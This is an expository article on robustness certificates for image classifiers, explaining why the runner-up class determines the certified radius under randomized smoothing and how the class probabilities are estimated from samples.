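# The runner-up class as the adversary's target in bounds on adversarial perturbations

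## Classifiers, runner-up classes and robustness certificates

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to an input, up to a stated size, can alter a classifier's answer. People want such proofs because neural networks can fail on inputs that look untouched. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) reproduces a well-known case in which a network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change too slight for a human to see. The problem is older than deep learning, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists work from 2004 on spam filters with the same weakness.

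Any such proof has to account for the classes the answer might change to. A classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, chooses among 1,000 classes, so each image has 999 other possible answers. Many certificates cover only the runner-up, the class that ranks second on the unaltered image. A theorem justifies this shortcut in some settings. In others, a smaller perturbation can change the answer to a lower-ranked class than to the runner-up, so a proof that covered only the runner-up would be wrong.

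### Scores, margins and the size of a change

A classifier computes one number for each class and returns the class with the highest number. Take a photograph of a cat and a classifier with three classes:

| Class | Score | Probability after softmax | Cat's lead in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5.0 | 84.4% | – |
| Dog | 3.0 | 11.4% | 2.0 |
| Fox | 2.0 | 4.2% | 3.0 |

The scores are the outputs of the network's last layer, and papers usually call them logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all three exponentials. This keeps the classes in the same order, so the predicted class stays the same, but it changes the gaps between them. Cat leads dog by 2.0 in score and by 73 percentage points in probability.

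Cat is the *predicted class*, or A in formulas. Dog has the second-highest score, which makes it the *runner-up*, or B. A *rival* is any class other than the predicted one, so dog and fox are both rivals. The *margin* over a rival $j$ is the predicted class's score minus that rival's score:

$$m_j(x) = z_A(x) - z_j(x)$$

Here $x$ is the image and $z_j(x)$ is the score of class $j$. The answer stays "cat" as long as every margin stays above zero. When no rival is named, "the margin" means the margin over the runner-up, which is 2.0 in this example.

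These names describe the ranking of classes on the unaltered image, so dog is still the runner-up even if a change to the image lifts fox above it. Papers also differ on whether they define the runner-up relative to the predicted class or the correct class. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, take the runner-up to be the highest-scoring incorrect class. The two definitions agree whenever the network classifies the unaltered image correctly.

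A *perturbation* is a change $\delta$ that someone adds to the input, so that the classifier receives $x + \delta$ instead of $x$. A *norm* measures its size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three that are common for images:

- The $L_0$ norm counts the pixels that differ.
- The $L_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length: square the change in each pixel value, add up the squares and take the square root.
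- The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, however many values change.

With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, a perturbation of Euclidean size 1 is enough to turn one grey-scale pixel from black to white. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that a perturbation of the same size could instead change ten pixels by 80 levels out of 255, 100 pixels by 25 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels.

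A radius is hard to interpret without its norm. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, changing every value by 8 levels gives a perturbation with an $L_\infty$ size of 8/255, or about 0.03, and a Euclidean size of about 1.7. Carlini and Wagner point out that none of these norms perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person. But a proof needs an exact definition of what the adversary may do, and a norm provides one.

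### Attacks and certificates

For a given image and norm, there is a distance below which no perturbation changes the answer and just beyond which some perturbation does. This is the true distance:

$$r(x) = \inf\{\,\|\delta\| : f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)\,\}$$

The function $f$ returns the predicted class, and "inf" means the greatest lower bound of the sizes in the set. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls the same quantity the local robust radius.

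Nobody can usually compute the true distance for a large network. In their survey *SoK*, Li, Xie and Li (2020) explain that exact verification is NP-complete, which in practice means that the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the radius that an exact method would certify. People therefore estimate the true distance from above and below.

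An *attack* searches for a perturbation that changes the classifier's answer, either to one chosen wrong class (a *targeted* attack) or to any wrong class (an *untargeted* one). A successful attack gives an upper bound on the true distance. If an attack on the cat picture succeeds with a perturbation of size 1.4, the true distance is at most 1.4. We learn very little from a failed attack, because the classifier may be robust or the search may have missed a perturbation that works. Zhao lists some reasons the search can miss one: the attack may be too weak, the optimization may be badly conditioned, or the network may mask the gradients, the slopes that steer the search.

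A *certificate* proves that no perturbation up to some size $R$, the *certified radius*, changes the answer, so $R$ is a lower bound on the true distance. If $R$ is 0.9, the certificate and the attack together place the true distance between 0.9 and 1.4. A better attack or a better proof narrows this range.

The proof shows only that the classifier's answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can be certified too. Researchers therefore usually report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images on which the classifier is both correct and provably stable at a given radius. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, get the same effect by setting the radius to zero for any image the classifier gets wrong.

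The size of the gap between the two bounds depends heavily on the network. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, measured both bounds on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with an $L_\infty$ limit of 2/255. One of their networks, trained with certification in mind, classified 79.21% of the unaltered images correctly. It withstood AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, on 68.39% of the images, and a verifier could prove robustness on 65.08%. On about 3.3% of the images, therefore, the attacks failed but the verifier could not prove robustness.

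The same researchers used an older network as a "teacher" for this one. The teacher was more accurate under attack, at 72.41%, but its certified accuracy was roughly zero. That estimate comes from the first ten images, none of which the verifier could settle within 1,000 seconds, so it is evidence that the teacher is hard to verify rather than fragile.

A certificate is *sound* if its radius never exceeds the true distance. As Jung and Szyller note, a single perturbation inside the certified radius that changes the prediction is enough to refute the certificate. By contrast, one more broken image does not contradict a report that 68% of images withstood some attack, because the report already includes failures on the other 32%. Some certificates rely on random sampling and are sound with a stated probability, such as 99.9%.

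Soundness alone does not make a method useful, since a method that returned a radius of zero for every image would be sound. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) pairs *sound* with *complete*, which describes a method that can always confirm robustness where it exists. Most certificates for large networks are sound but incomplete, so they sometimes fail to certify an image that is robust.

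A bound is *tight* if nobody could enlarge it without further information about the classifier. Suppose that a certificate for the cat picture used only the three scores in the table. Countless classifiers give the picture exactly those scores, and the bound would have to hold for all of them. It would therefore be zero, because however small a change to the picture is, some of these classifiers would respond to it with a different label. Every useful certificate uses additional information, such as the network's weights, a limit on how fast its scores can change, or its answers on noisy copies of the image.

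A tight bound is the largest one that this information supports. It can still be far below the true distance, because the actual classifier may be much more robust than the least robust classifier consistent with the same information. Cohen and colleagues prove that their certificate is tight in this strict sense. Other papers use the word more loosely, for any bound close to the true distance.

### Which rival the proof has to cover

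The adversary and the person writing the proof are in unequal positions. To change the answer, the adversary needs only one rival to overtake cat, and any rival will do. The proof has to exclude them all. Let $r_j(x)$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that brings rival $j$ level with the predicted class. Then

$$r(x) = \min_{j \neq A} r_j(x)$$

and the certified radius must not exceed the smallest of these distances. The question is which rival it belongs to.

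The runner-up class has the smallest margin to close, but another class may take a smaller perturbation to reach, because a perturbation can reduce some margins faster than others. Suppose a classifier predicts cat, with dog 2.0 behind and fox 3.0 behind. A perturbation of size 1 can cut cat's margin over dog by at most 1 and its margin over fox by at most 3, and these limits grow in proportion to the size. Dog then needs a perturbation of size 2 to draw level, while fox needs only size 1. A certificate with a radius of 2, based on dog alone, would therefore be unsound. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) makes the same point about attacks, that the classes with the highest scores are not, in general, the ones that take the smallest perturbation to reach.

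There are three common ways to choose what the proof compares with the predicted class.

Some certificates use only the top class, A, and the runner-up, B. Cohen and colleagues compute their radius from the probabilities of A and B under randomized smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most frequent answer. Massena and colleagues build networks with a known limit on how fast the outputs can change, and compute the radius from the difference between the top two scores. Such a certificate is sound only if the proof also shows that no lower-ranked class can overtake A before B does.

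In the formulation that Li and colleagues use, the verifier computes, for each rival class, the smallest margin that any allowed perturbation can produce. If that margin is above zero for every rival, the image is safe. With the speeds above, dog allows a radius of 2 and fox a radius of 1, so the certified radius cannot exceed 1. This method doesn't depend on which class is the runner-up, but it requires more comparisons, up to 999 for an ImageNet classifier.

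The proof can also treat dog and fox as a single class, "not cat". Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) call this a "merged superclass" in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*. Merging is sound for probabilities because neither dog nor fox can be more probable than the two combined. It is also simple, because only the predicted class's probability has to be estimated.

But merging can discard a lot of information. Suppose that, for a blurrier picture, the classifier answers "cat" on 45% of the noisy copies, "dog" on 30% and "fox" on 25%. Cat leads dog by 15 points but loses to "not cat", which has 55%, so the merged comparison gives no radius. Delattre and colleagues note that this happens whenever the predicted class has a probability of one half or less, while a comparison with the runner-up can still certify a radius.

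"Worst case" has two nearly opposite meanings in this literature. Here it means worst for the defender, either the rival class that the smallest perturbation can bring level with the predicted class or the most harmful perturbation of a given size. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) use "worst-case perturbations" in this sense in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Carlini and Wagner, who write as attackers, use "worst case" for the target class that is hardest to reach. For the cat picture, the defender's worst case is fox, and Carlini and Wagner's would be dog.

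## Why the runner-up is the class to guard against under random noise

Under randomized smoothing, a certificate that holds against the runner-up also holds against every other rival class. With Gaussian noise, a perturbation of a given size can raise a class's probability only up to a limit. That limit depends only on the class's starting probability, and it is higher for classes that start higher. Cohen and colleagues derived an exact radius from this limit, using a lemma from the theory of statistical tests.

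### How randomized smoothing works

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier out of an existing one, the *base classifier*, which can be any network at all. To classify an image:

1. Choose a noise level $\sigma$ (sigma).
2. Make many copies of the image. To every pixel value of every copy, add a fresh random number from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$.
3. Run the base classifier on each copy and count the labels.
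4. Return the most frequent label.

This procedure is the *smoothed classifier*. In symbols,

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

where $f$ is the base classifier and $\varepsilon$ is the noise. Write $p_c$ for the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the label $c$. These probabilities have nothing to do with softmax: a copy counts as one vote for "cat" whether the network was 51% or 99% confident.

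Suppose we add random noise to copies of a cat picture, at a noise level of 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and the base classifier labels 70% of the noisy copies "cat", 20% "dog" and 10% "fox". For now we treat these shares as exact, although in practice people have to estimate them from a finite sample.

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise at this level has a Euclidean length of about 28, while the certified radius for the cat picture will turn out to be 0.34. If an adversary moves the image by 0.34, the distribution of noisy copies around the new image still shares about 73% of its probability with the distribution around the old one. The base classifier receives much the same copies as before, so the vote can't change by much.

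More noise gives more overlap, but it also makes images harder for the base classifier to label. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier was right on 67% of the images at $\sigma = 0.25$, and they could certify 49% at a radius of 0.5. At $\sigma = 1$, it was right on only 44%, but they could certify 12% at a radius of 3. They trained the base classifiers on noisy images because a network trained only on clean images may mislabel noisy ones.

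### How far a perturbation can move one class

A perturbation $\delta$ of length $r$ moves the centre of the noise cloud from $x$ to $x + \delta$. How far above 20% can this raise the probability of dog?

We know only the base classifier's percentages, so the answer has to hold for the worst classifier that fits them. That classifier labels 20% of the original cloud "dog" and as much of the shifted cloud "dog" as possible.

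The Neyman–Pearson lemma, from 1933, answers this question in a different setting. A statistician sees one sample and has to say which of two known distributions it came from. If it came from the first, the statistician may wrongly answer "second" at most 20% of the time. According to the lemma, the best rule is to answer "second" for the samples with the highest ratio of the second distribution's density to the first's, adding samples in descending order of that ratio until the probability of this error reaches 20%.

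Replace "second" with "dog" and this is the painting problem. For two Gaussian clouds with the same $\sigma$, the ratio of densities at a point $z$ is

$$\frac{q_{x+\delta}(z)}{q_x(z)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\delta^{T} z}{\sigma^2} + \text{constant}\right)$$

It depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of the perturbation $\delta$, so the worst-case dog region is a *half-space*, meaning everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$.

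The remaining calculation is one-dimensional. We measure positions along $\delta$ from $x$, in units of $\sigma$. The original cloud becomes a standard bell curve centred at 0, and the shifted cloud becomes the same curve centred at $r/\sigma$. Let $\Phi(t)$ be the share of the standard bell curve to the left of $t$, so that $\Phi(0)$ is 50% and $\Phi(1)$ is about 84%. Its inverse $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a share back into a position.

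The dog region has to hold the rightmost 20% of the original curve, so it starts at $-\Phi^{-1}(0.20)$, or 0.84. When the curve moves right by $r/\sigma$, more of it crosses that boundary. For any rival $j$, the result is

$$P\big(f(x+\delta+\varepsilon)=j\big) \;\le\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_j) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

The limit for cat comes from the same lemma in reverse. To make cat lose as much as possible, paint "cat" where the ratio is lowest, which is the half-space on the near side:

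$$P\big(f(x+\delta+\varepsilon)=A\big) \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

Researchers still work with this pair of limits. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, use them as the standard bounds for Gaussian smoothing. For the cat picture they give:

| Length of perturbation | Cat, at least | Dog, at most | Fox, at most |
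|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.1 | 62.7% | 26.1% | 14.0% |
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 32.9% | 18.9% |
| 0.3 | 47.0% | 40.5% | 24.8% |
| 0.34 | 43.7% | 43.7% | 27.5% |

In the lower rows, the three limits add up to more than 100%, so no classifier can reach all of them at once. The proof still holds because it compares cat with one other class at a time.

### From the two limits to a radius

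Cat stays ahead of rival $j$ as long as cat's lower limit is above the rival's upper limit. Since $\Phi$ is an increasing function, we can drop it from both sides:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{r}{\sigma} \;>\; \Phi^{-1}(p_j) + \frac{r}{\sigma}$$

Solving for $r$ gives the distance at which cat is safe from that rival:

$$r \;<\; \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_j)\Big)$$

The factor of one half is there because cat may be falling while the rival rises. For the cat picture this gives 0.34 against dog and 0.45 against fox. The certificate has to cover both, so it takes the smaller distance, which belongs to the rival with the largest $p_j$. That is the runner-up, and the radius is

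$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

The formula stays valid with any lower bound on $p_A$ and any upper bound on the other classes' probabilities, as long as the lower bound is at least as large as the upper bound. It can therefore be used with estimates. The radius grows without limit as $p_A$ approaches 1 and $p_B$ approaches 0.

### Why the highest rival binds

The proof holds for any perturbation of length $r$, including one designed to produce "fox", so it doesn't require the adversary to aim for "dog". It gives a bound for every rival class, and the runner-up appears only at the last step, when we find the most restrictive of these bounds.

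Only two facts matter for that step. Write $G_r(p)$ for the highest probability that a rival can reach if it starts at $p$ and the perturbation has length $r$. The function $G_r$ is the same for every rival, and it increases with $p$. Therefore

$$\max_{j \neq A} G_r(p_j) = G_r\Big(\max_{j \neq A} p_j\Big) = G_r(p_B)$$

The same reasoning applies beyond Gaussian noise, to any method that bounds each rival class's probability after the perturbation by the same increasing function of its probability before it. The runner-up then has the highest bound, so the method can ignore the other rivals. If the function differs between classes, the method has to check them too. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) relies on this monotonicity when it certifies a prediction against only the second most likely class.

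The same function applies to both classes, but the limit on how fast a class can gain probability depends on its current probability. At the start, with $\sigma = 0.5$, dog can gain at most 56 percentage points per unit of perturbation and fox at most 35, entirely because they start at different probabilities. If fox reached 20%, where dog starts, its limit would also be 56 points per unit.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, found a change of scale that removes even this difference. They proved that if we replace each class's probability $p$ with $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, a perturbation of length $r$ changes each transformed probability by at most $r/\sigma$. The maximum change per unit of perturbation, here $1/\sigma$, is called the Lipschitz constant.

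On the new scale, cat is at 0.52, dog at −0.84 and fox at −1.28. With $\sigma = 0.5$, each can move by at most 2 per unit of perturbation, so any gap can shrink by at most 4 per unit. Cat's lead of 1.37 over dog therefore lasts for a distance of at least 0.34, and its lead of 1.81 over fox for at least 0.45, the same distances as before. Salman and colleagues state explicitly that the bound is smallest for the class with the largest $p_B$, which is the runner-up.

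*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) contains the same lemma but applies it more broadly, to guarantee the order of any two entries in a list of smoothed scores. The entries need not be the top two or represent classes.

A looser bound can give a smaller radius without changing which class determines it. Salman and colleagues also prove a cruder limit, under which a class's probability can change by at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$ per unit of perturbation. This limit is also the same for all classes, so the runner-up still determines the radius. But the radius for the cat picture drops from 0.34 to 0.16, and at this noise level it could never exceed 0.31, however confident the classifier was.

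All of this applies to the bound. In the actual network, fox may still be closer than dog, but the certificate remains sound because the proof shows that both are at least 0.34 away.

### A classifier that reaches the limit

The radius $R$ is tight, meaning that no proof can give a larger one from the same probabilities. For every perturbation longer than $R$, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier that has exactly these probabilities at $x$ and whose smoothed prediction changes under that perturbation.

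The construction uses the two half-spaces from the proof at the same time. For the cat picture, pick any direction for the perturbation and divide the space of images with two flat boundaries at right angles to it:

- Everything up to a distance of 0.26 from the picture, along the chosen direction, gets the label "cat". This half-space contains the picture and 70% of the noise around it.
- Everything beyond a distance of 0.42 gets the label "dog". This half-space holds 20% of the noise.
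- The slab between the two boundaries gets the label "fox" and holds the remaining 10%.

As the picture moves in the chosen direction, cat loses and dog gains exactly as much as the two limits allow, since these are the regions that define the limits. After a distance of 0.34, the picture is in the middle of the slab, equally far from the cat and dog regions, so cat and dog tie at 43.7% each and fox has 12.6%. Beyond that point, dog is ahead of cat. The radius $R$ is the distance from the original picture to the middle of the slab.

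This works for every perturbation longer than 0.34, because the direction was arbitrary. The perturbations that can be certified from the class probabilities alone form exactly a Euclidean ball. The bad classifier is different for each direction, and a real network need not resemble any of them.

The same picture shows why details about the lower-ranked classes don't help. If we learned that the last 10% was 6% "fox" and 4% "wolf", we could cut the slab into two parallel layers holding those shares of the noise and label them accordingly. The regions for cat and dog would stay where they were, so the two would still tie at 0.34. This works for any exact list of probabilities, however many classes it has, because whatever cat and dog leave over fits in the slab. A complete list for all 1,000 ImageNet classes would give the same radius as the top two entries.

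With two classes there is no slab, and the worst case is an ordinary linear classifier, which separates the classes with a single flat boundary. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing leaves such a classifier's answers unchanged and that the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary.

### When the two probabilities exceed one

The tightness proof needs $p_A + p_B \le 1$. Otherwise the two half-spaces overlap, and some images would have to carry both labels.

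The true probabilities always satisfy $p_A + p_B \le 1$, but estimates may not, because they use a lower bound for $p_A$ and an upper bound for $p_B$. Suppose the bounds are 0.75 for cat and 0.30 for dog. At $\sigma = 0.5$ the formula gives a valid radius of 0.30. But if cat has a probability of at least 0.75, dog can have at most 0.25, and using 0.25 in place of 0.30 gives a larger radius of 0.34, which is also valid. Cohen and colleagues therefore call the condition mild, because whenever it fails, replacing $p_B$ with $1 - p_A$ gives a larger radius.

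### When the noise level depends on the input

The derivation also assumes that the noise level is the same at $x$ and at $x + \delta$. Some researchers would rather use little noise for images near a decision boundary and more for images far from one. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) analyzed how this affects the proof.

Let $\sigma_0$ be the noise level at the original image and $\sigma_1$ the level at the perturbed one. The Neyman–Pearson lemma still applies, but the ratio of densities no longer depends only on the position along $\delta$, so the worst-case region for the rival is no longer a half-space. It is a ball if $\sigma_0$ is larger, and everything outside a ball if $\sigma_1$ is larger. The probability of such a region has no simple formula, so Súkeník and colleagues compute it numerically from a chi-squared distribution.

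The runner-up is still the class to guard against. For a given pair of images, a rival that starts with a higher probability gets a larger region of the same family, so the limit on its probability is higher too. However, the radius shrinks, and in high dimensions it can shrink to zero.

The length of the noise reveals the noise level. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a length of about 27.7 and rarely strays from that by more than 1, while noise with $\sigma = 0.475$ has a length of about 26.3. A base classifier designed to exploit this could label images "dog" only inside a ball around the original image that noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ almost never enters and noise with $\sigma = 0.475$ usually does. If the noise level then dropped from 0.5 to 0.475, the smoothed classifier's prediction could change even if the image had hardly moved.

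Súkeník and colleagues calculated how similar the two noise levels must be. When the predicted class has a probability of 99.9%, no certificate is possible at any distance if $\sigma_1/\sigma_0$ falls below these thresholds:

| Data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits, 784 values) | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | 0.953 |
| ImageNet (196,608 values) | 0.994 |

For comparison, a constant $\sigma$ of 0.5 would certify a radius of about 1.5 at the same probability. Súkeník and colleagues also prove that, for a given $p_A$ and $\sigma_0$, varying the noise never gives a larger certificate than keeping it constant, so any gain has to come from choosing a better $\sigma_0$ for each image.

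They get valid certificates by limiting how fast the noise level may change from one image to the next. In their tests on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, this beat constant noise at base levels of 0.12 and 0.25 and was generally worse at 0.50. They also found that several earlier papers had no valid proof for their radii, because those papers picked the best noise level for each test image separately and then used the constant-noise formula.

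### Merging all rivals into one

The one-against-the-rest certificate compares cat with the merged class "not cat", which has probability $1 - p_A$. Put this in place of $p_B$ and use the symmetry of the bell curve, which makes $\Phi^{-1}(1-p_A)$ equal to $-\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The radius becomes

$$R_{\text{rest}} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

More directly, if cat keeps more than half of the votes, no rival can beat it. The formula gives the distance up to which the lower limit on cat's share of the votes stays above 50%.

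For the cat picture the merged radius is 0.26, against 0.34 for the runner-up certificate. In the worst-case construction, 0.26 is the distance to the near edge of the slab and 0.34 is the distance to its middle. The runner-up certificate is therefore ahead by half the width of the slab. The slab holds all the classes other than the top two, so the advantage depends on how much probability they have. With $\sigma = 0.5$:

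| Predicted class | Runner-up | All other classes | Runner-up certificate | One-against-the-rest certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 1.17 | 1.16 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.23 | none |

In the first row, the runner-up has nearly all of the remaining probability, and merging reduces the radius by less than 1%. In the second row, merging reduces it by more than half. In the third, cat is three times as probable as the runner-up and would remain the top class up to a distance of 0.23, but the merged certificate guarantees no radius because cat's probability is below 50%.

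The gap can be even wider when there are many classes. If an ImageNet classifier gave 45% to one class and spread the other 55% evenly over the remaining 999, the runner-up certificate would reach 0.78 and the merged one would again fail. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) also says the difference arises when $p_A$ is small.

*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) states that, with exact probabilities, the runner-up certificate is never worse than the merged one and is better only if $p_A + p_B$ is less than 1. The merged certificate is not tight when there are more than two classes.

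Even so, most people use the simpler merged version. Cohen and colleagues prove their theorem for the top two classes, but their published certification procedure sets $p_B$ to $1 - p_A$. According to *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020), the most prominent implementations all certify from the top class alone.

### Two earlier proofs

Two groups proved a radius for smoothing in 2018, before Cohen and colleagues, using tools from other fields. Both bounds are smaller than the one Cohen and colleagues proved, and in both, the focus on the top two classes follows from the proof.

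*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) adapts a method for protecting personal data. A randomized computation on a database is *differentially private* if changing one record barely changes the probability of any result. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. Random noise makes the classifier's output private in the same sense, so a small change to the pixels can't alter the probabilities by much.

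The definition has two parameters, here $\beta$ and $\gamma$. When the image changes within the permitted size, no probability may grow to more than $e^{\beta}$ times its old value plus $\gamma$. Applied to a rival this gives a ceiling, and applied in the other direction to cat it gives a floor:

$$p_j' \le e^{\beta} p_j + \gamma, \qquad p_A' \ge e^{-\beta}(p_A - \gamma)$$

where the primes mark the probabilities after the perturbation. The ceiling is once more the same increasing function for every rival, so only the largest $p_j$ matters. The prediction is safe if

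$$p_A > e^{2\beta}\, p_B + (1 + e^{\beta})\,\gamma$$

A standard formula for Gaussian noise links the two parameters to the size $L$ of the perturbation:

$$L = \frac{\sigma\beta}{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\gamma)}}, \qquad \beta \le 1$$

The certified radius is the largest $L$ for which some choice of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ meets the condition.

For the cat picture this gives a radius of 0.10, less than a third of the exact 0.34, because the limits on the individual classes are too loose. At a distance of 0.10, the privacy bound allows dog to rise to 38% and cat to fall to 38%. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that dog can't rise above 26% at that distance and cat can't fall below 62%.

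Lecuyer and colleagues placed a small noise-adding network in front of Inception, Google's large image classifier, and obtained the first certificates for a network of that size on ImageNet. They certified about 60% of the test images at a radius of 0.1.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) uses a two-part proof based on *Rényi divergence*, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, with a tuning parameter $\alpha$.

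Adding Gaussian noise to two images a distance $r$ apart gives two distributions whose divergence is $\alpha r^2 / 2\sigma^2$. Passing both through the base classifier cannot increase the divergence, so the divergence between the two sets of class probabilities is at most this value.

The other half is about the classes. Starting from 70% cat, 20% dog and 10% fox, what is the smallest divergence to any distribution in which cat does not win? Li and colleagues answer with an exchange argument. Suppose that the new distribution gave fox more than dog. Swapping the two shares would bring it closer to the original, in which dog had more, and cat would still not win. The closest distribution therefore keeps the rivals in their old order and makes cat and dog tie. The smallest divergence is

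$$-\ln\!\left(1 - p_A - p_B + 2\left(\frac{p_A^{\,1-\alpha} + p_B^{\,1-\alpha}}{2}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\right)$$

The prediction cannot change as long as the divergence between the noise distributions is below this value. The certified radius is the largest $r$ that meets this condition for some $\alpha > 1$.

The cat picture gets a radius of 0.29, nearly three times the privacy bound and about 16% below the exact one. The remaining gap comes from reducing the difference between two clouds to a single number. Some pairs of class distributions satisfy the divergence limit even though no division of image space could produce them. The Neyman–Pearson lemma rules those pairs out because it applies to the regions themselves.

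Li and colleagues extend the method to Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. It suits perturbations that we measure by the $L_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. With $\lambda$ as the scale of the noise, the radius is

$$-\lambda \ln(1 - p_A + p_B)$$

For the cat picture that is $0.69\lambda$. They cite a proof that this bound is tight when there are two classes.

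## Estimating the runner-up's probability from samples

The radius formulas for randomized smoothing use the probabilities of the predicted class and the runner-up, but nobody can calculate these exactly for a neural network. We can only estimate them by running the network on a finite number of noisy copies of the input and counting the labels, so each estimate has some random error. The class that comes second in the count may not be the true runner-up.

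Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes labels 10,000 noisy copies of a cat picture like this:

| Cat | Dog | Fox | Wolf | 996 other classes together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,200 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 900 | 1,200 |

If these shares were the exact probabilities, the one-against-the-rest certificate would give a radius of 0.050σ and the runner-up certificate 0.543σ. Allowing for sampling error at the usual confidence level of 99.9% reduces the radii to about 0.01σ and 0.50σ. With ten times as many copies and the same shares, they would be 0.038σ and 0.529σ. More samples can't close the gap between the two certificates, because most of it comes from merging the rival classes into one.

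### Confidence limits and the error budget

Papers on randomized smoothing usually rely on the Clopper–Pearson interval, a method from 1934 for estimating a probability from a count. To find a lower limit for cat, we look for the values that are too small to explain 5,200 votes. If cat's true probability were 50%, a count of 5,200 or more would turn up about three times in 100,000 runs, so 50% is implausible. At 51% it would turn up about 2% of the time. The lower limit is the value at which it would turn up exactly once in 1,000 runs, which is 50.45%. For $k$ votes out of $n$, the lower and upper limits are

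$$\underline{p} = \inf\{p : P(\mathrm{Bin}(n,p) \ge k) > \alpha\}, \qquad \overline{p} = \sup\{p : P(\mathrm{Bin}(n,p) \le k) > \alpha\}$$

where $\mathrm{Bin}(n,p)$ is the number of successes in $n$ independent trials with success probability $p$.

The *error budget* α is the largest acceptable probability that the procedure returns an unjustified radius, and it is usually set to 0.001. At that rate, anyone who certifies 10,000 images should expect up to ten unjustified certificates. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction for certified accuracy that accounts for these errors. For 10,000 images, it subtracts only about 0.2 percentage points, at 99.9% confidence.

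A finite sample also limits the radius. Even if all $n$ copies get the label "cat", the lower limit on that label's probability is $\alpha^{1/n}$, which is below 1. The radius can therefore be at most 3.20σ with 10,000 copies and 3.81σ with 100,000. This is why plots of certified accuracy fall abruptly to zero at some radius.

Clopper–Pearson limits are slightly conservative. There are only $n+1$ possible counts, so the limits can take only $n+1$ values, and for most probabilities the actual error is below α. In *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, Václav Voráček makes the error exactly α by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and using it to interpolate between neighbouring limits. Voráček also proves that no other valid interval is better. The improvement is largest for probabilities close to 1. With 100,000 unanimous votes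 and a draw of 0.5, for example, the radius rises from 3.81σ to 3.84σ. The user must keep the first draw, because redrawing until the radius looks good would void the guarantee.

A runner-up certificate needs at least two limits, a lower one for cat's probability and an upper one for its rivals', and any of them could fail. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the allowed failure probability $\alpha$ equally among the $m$ limits. If each limit fails with probability at most $\alpha/m$, the probability that any of them fails is at most $\alpha$. This holds even when the limits depend on one another, as they do here because a vote for dog can't also count for cat.

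Dividing the budget increases the margin of error only slowly. Halving the budget from 0.001 to 0.0005 moves a limit from about 3.09 to 3.29 standard errors from the observed share. Dividing the original 0.001 by 1,000 moves the limit to about 4.75 standard errors, making the margin of error about 50% larger than with the full budget.

### Replacing the runner-up with everything else

Cohen and colleagues avoid estimating the runner-up at all. Their procedure is:

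1. Label a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most frequent label as a guess at the predicted class A.
2. Label a much larger number of fresh copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes for A.
3. Compute the lower limit $\underline{p_A}$, using the whole budget α.
4. Use $1-\underline{p_A}$ as the upper limit for every rival. If $\underline{p_A}$ is above one half, return the one-against-the-rest radius. Otherwise, return no radius.

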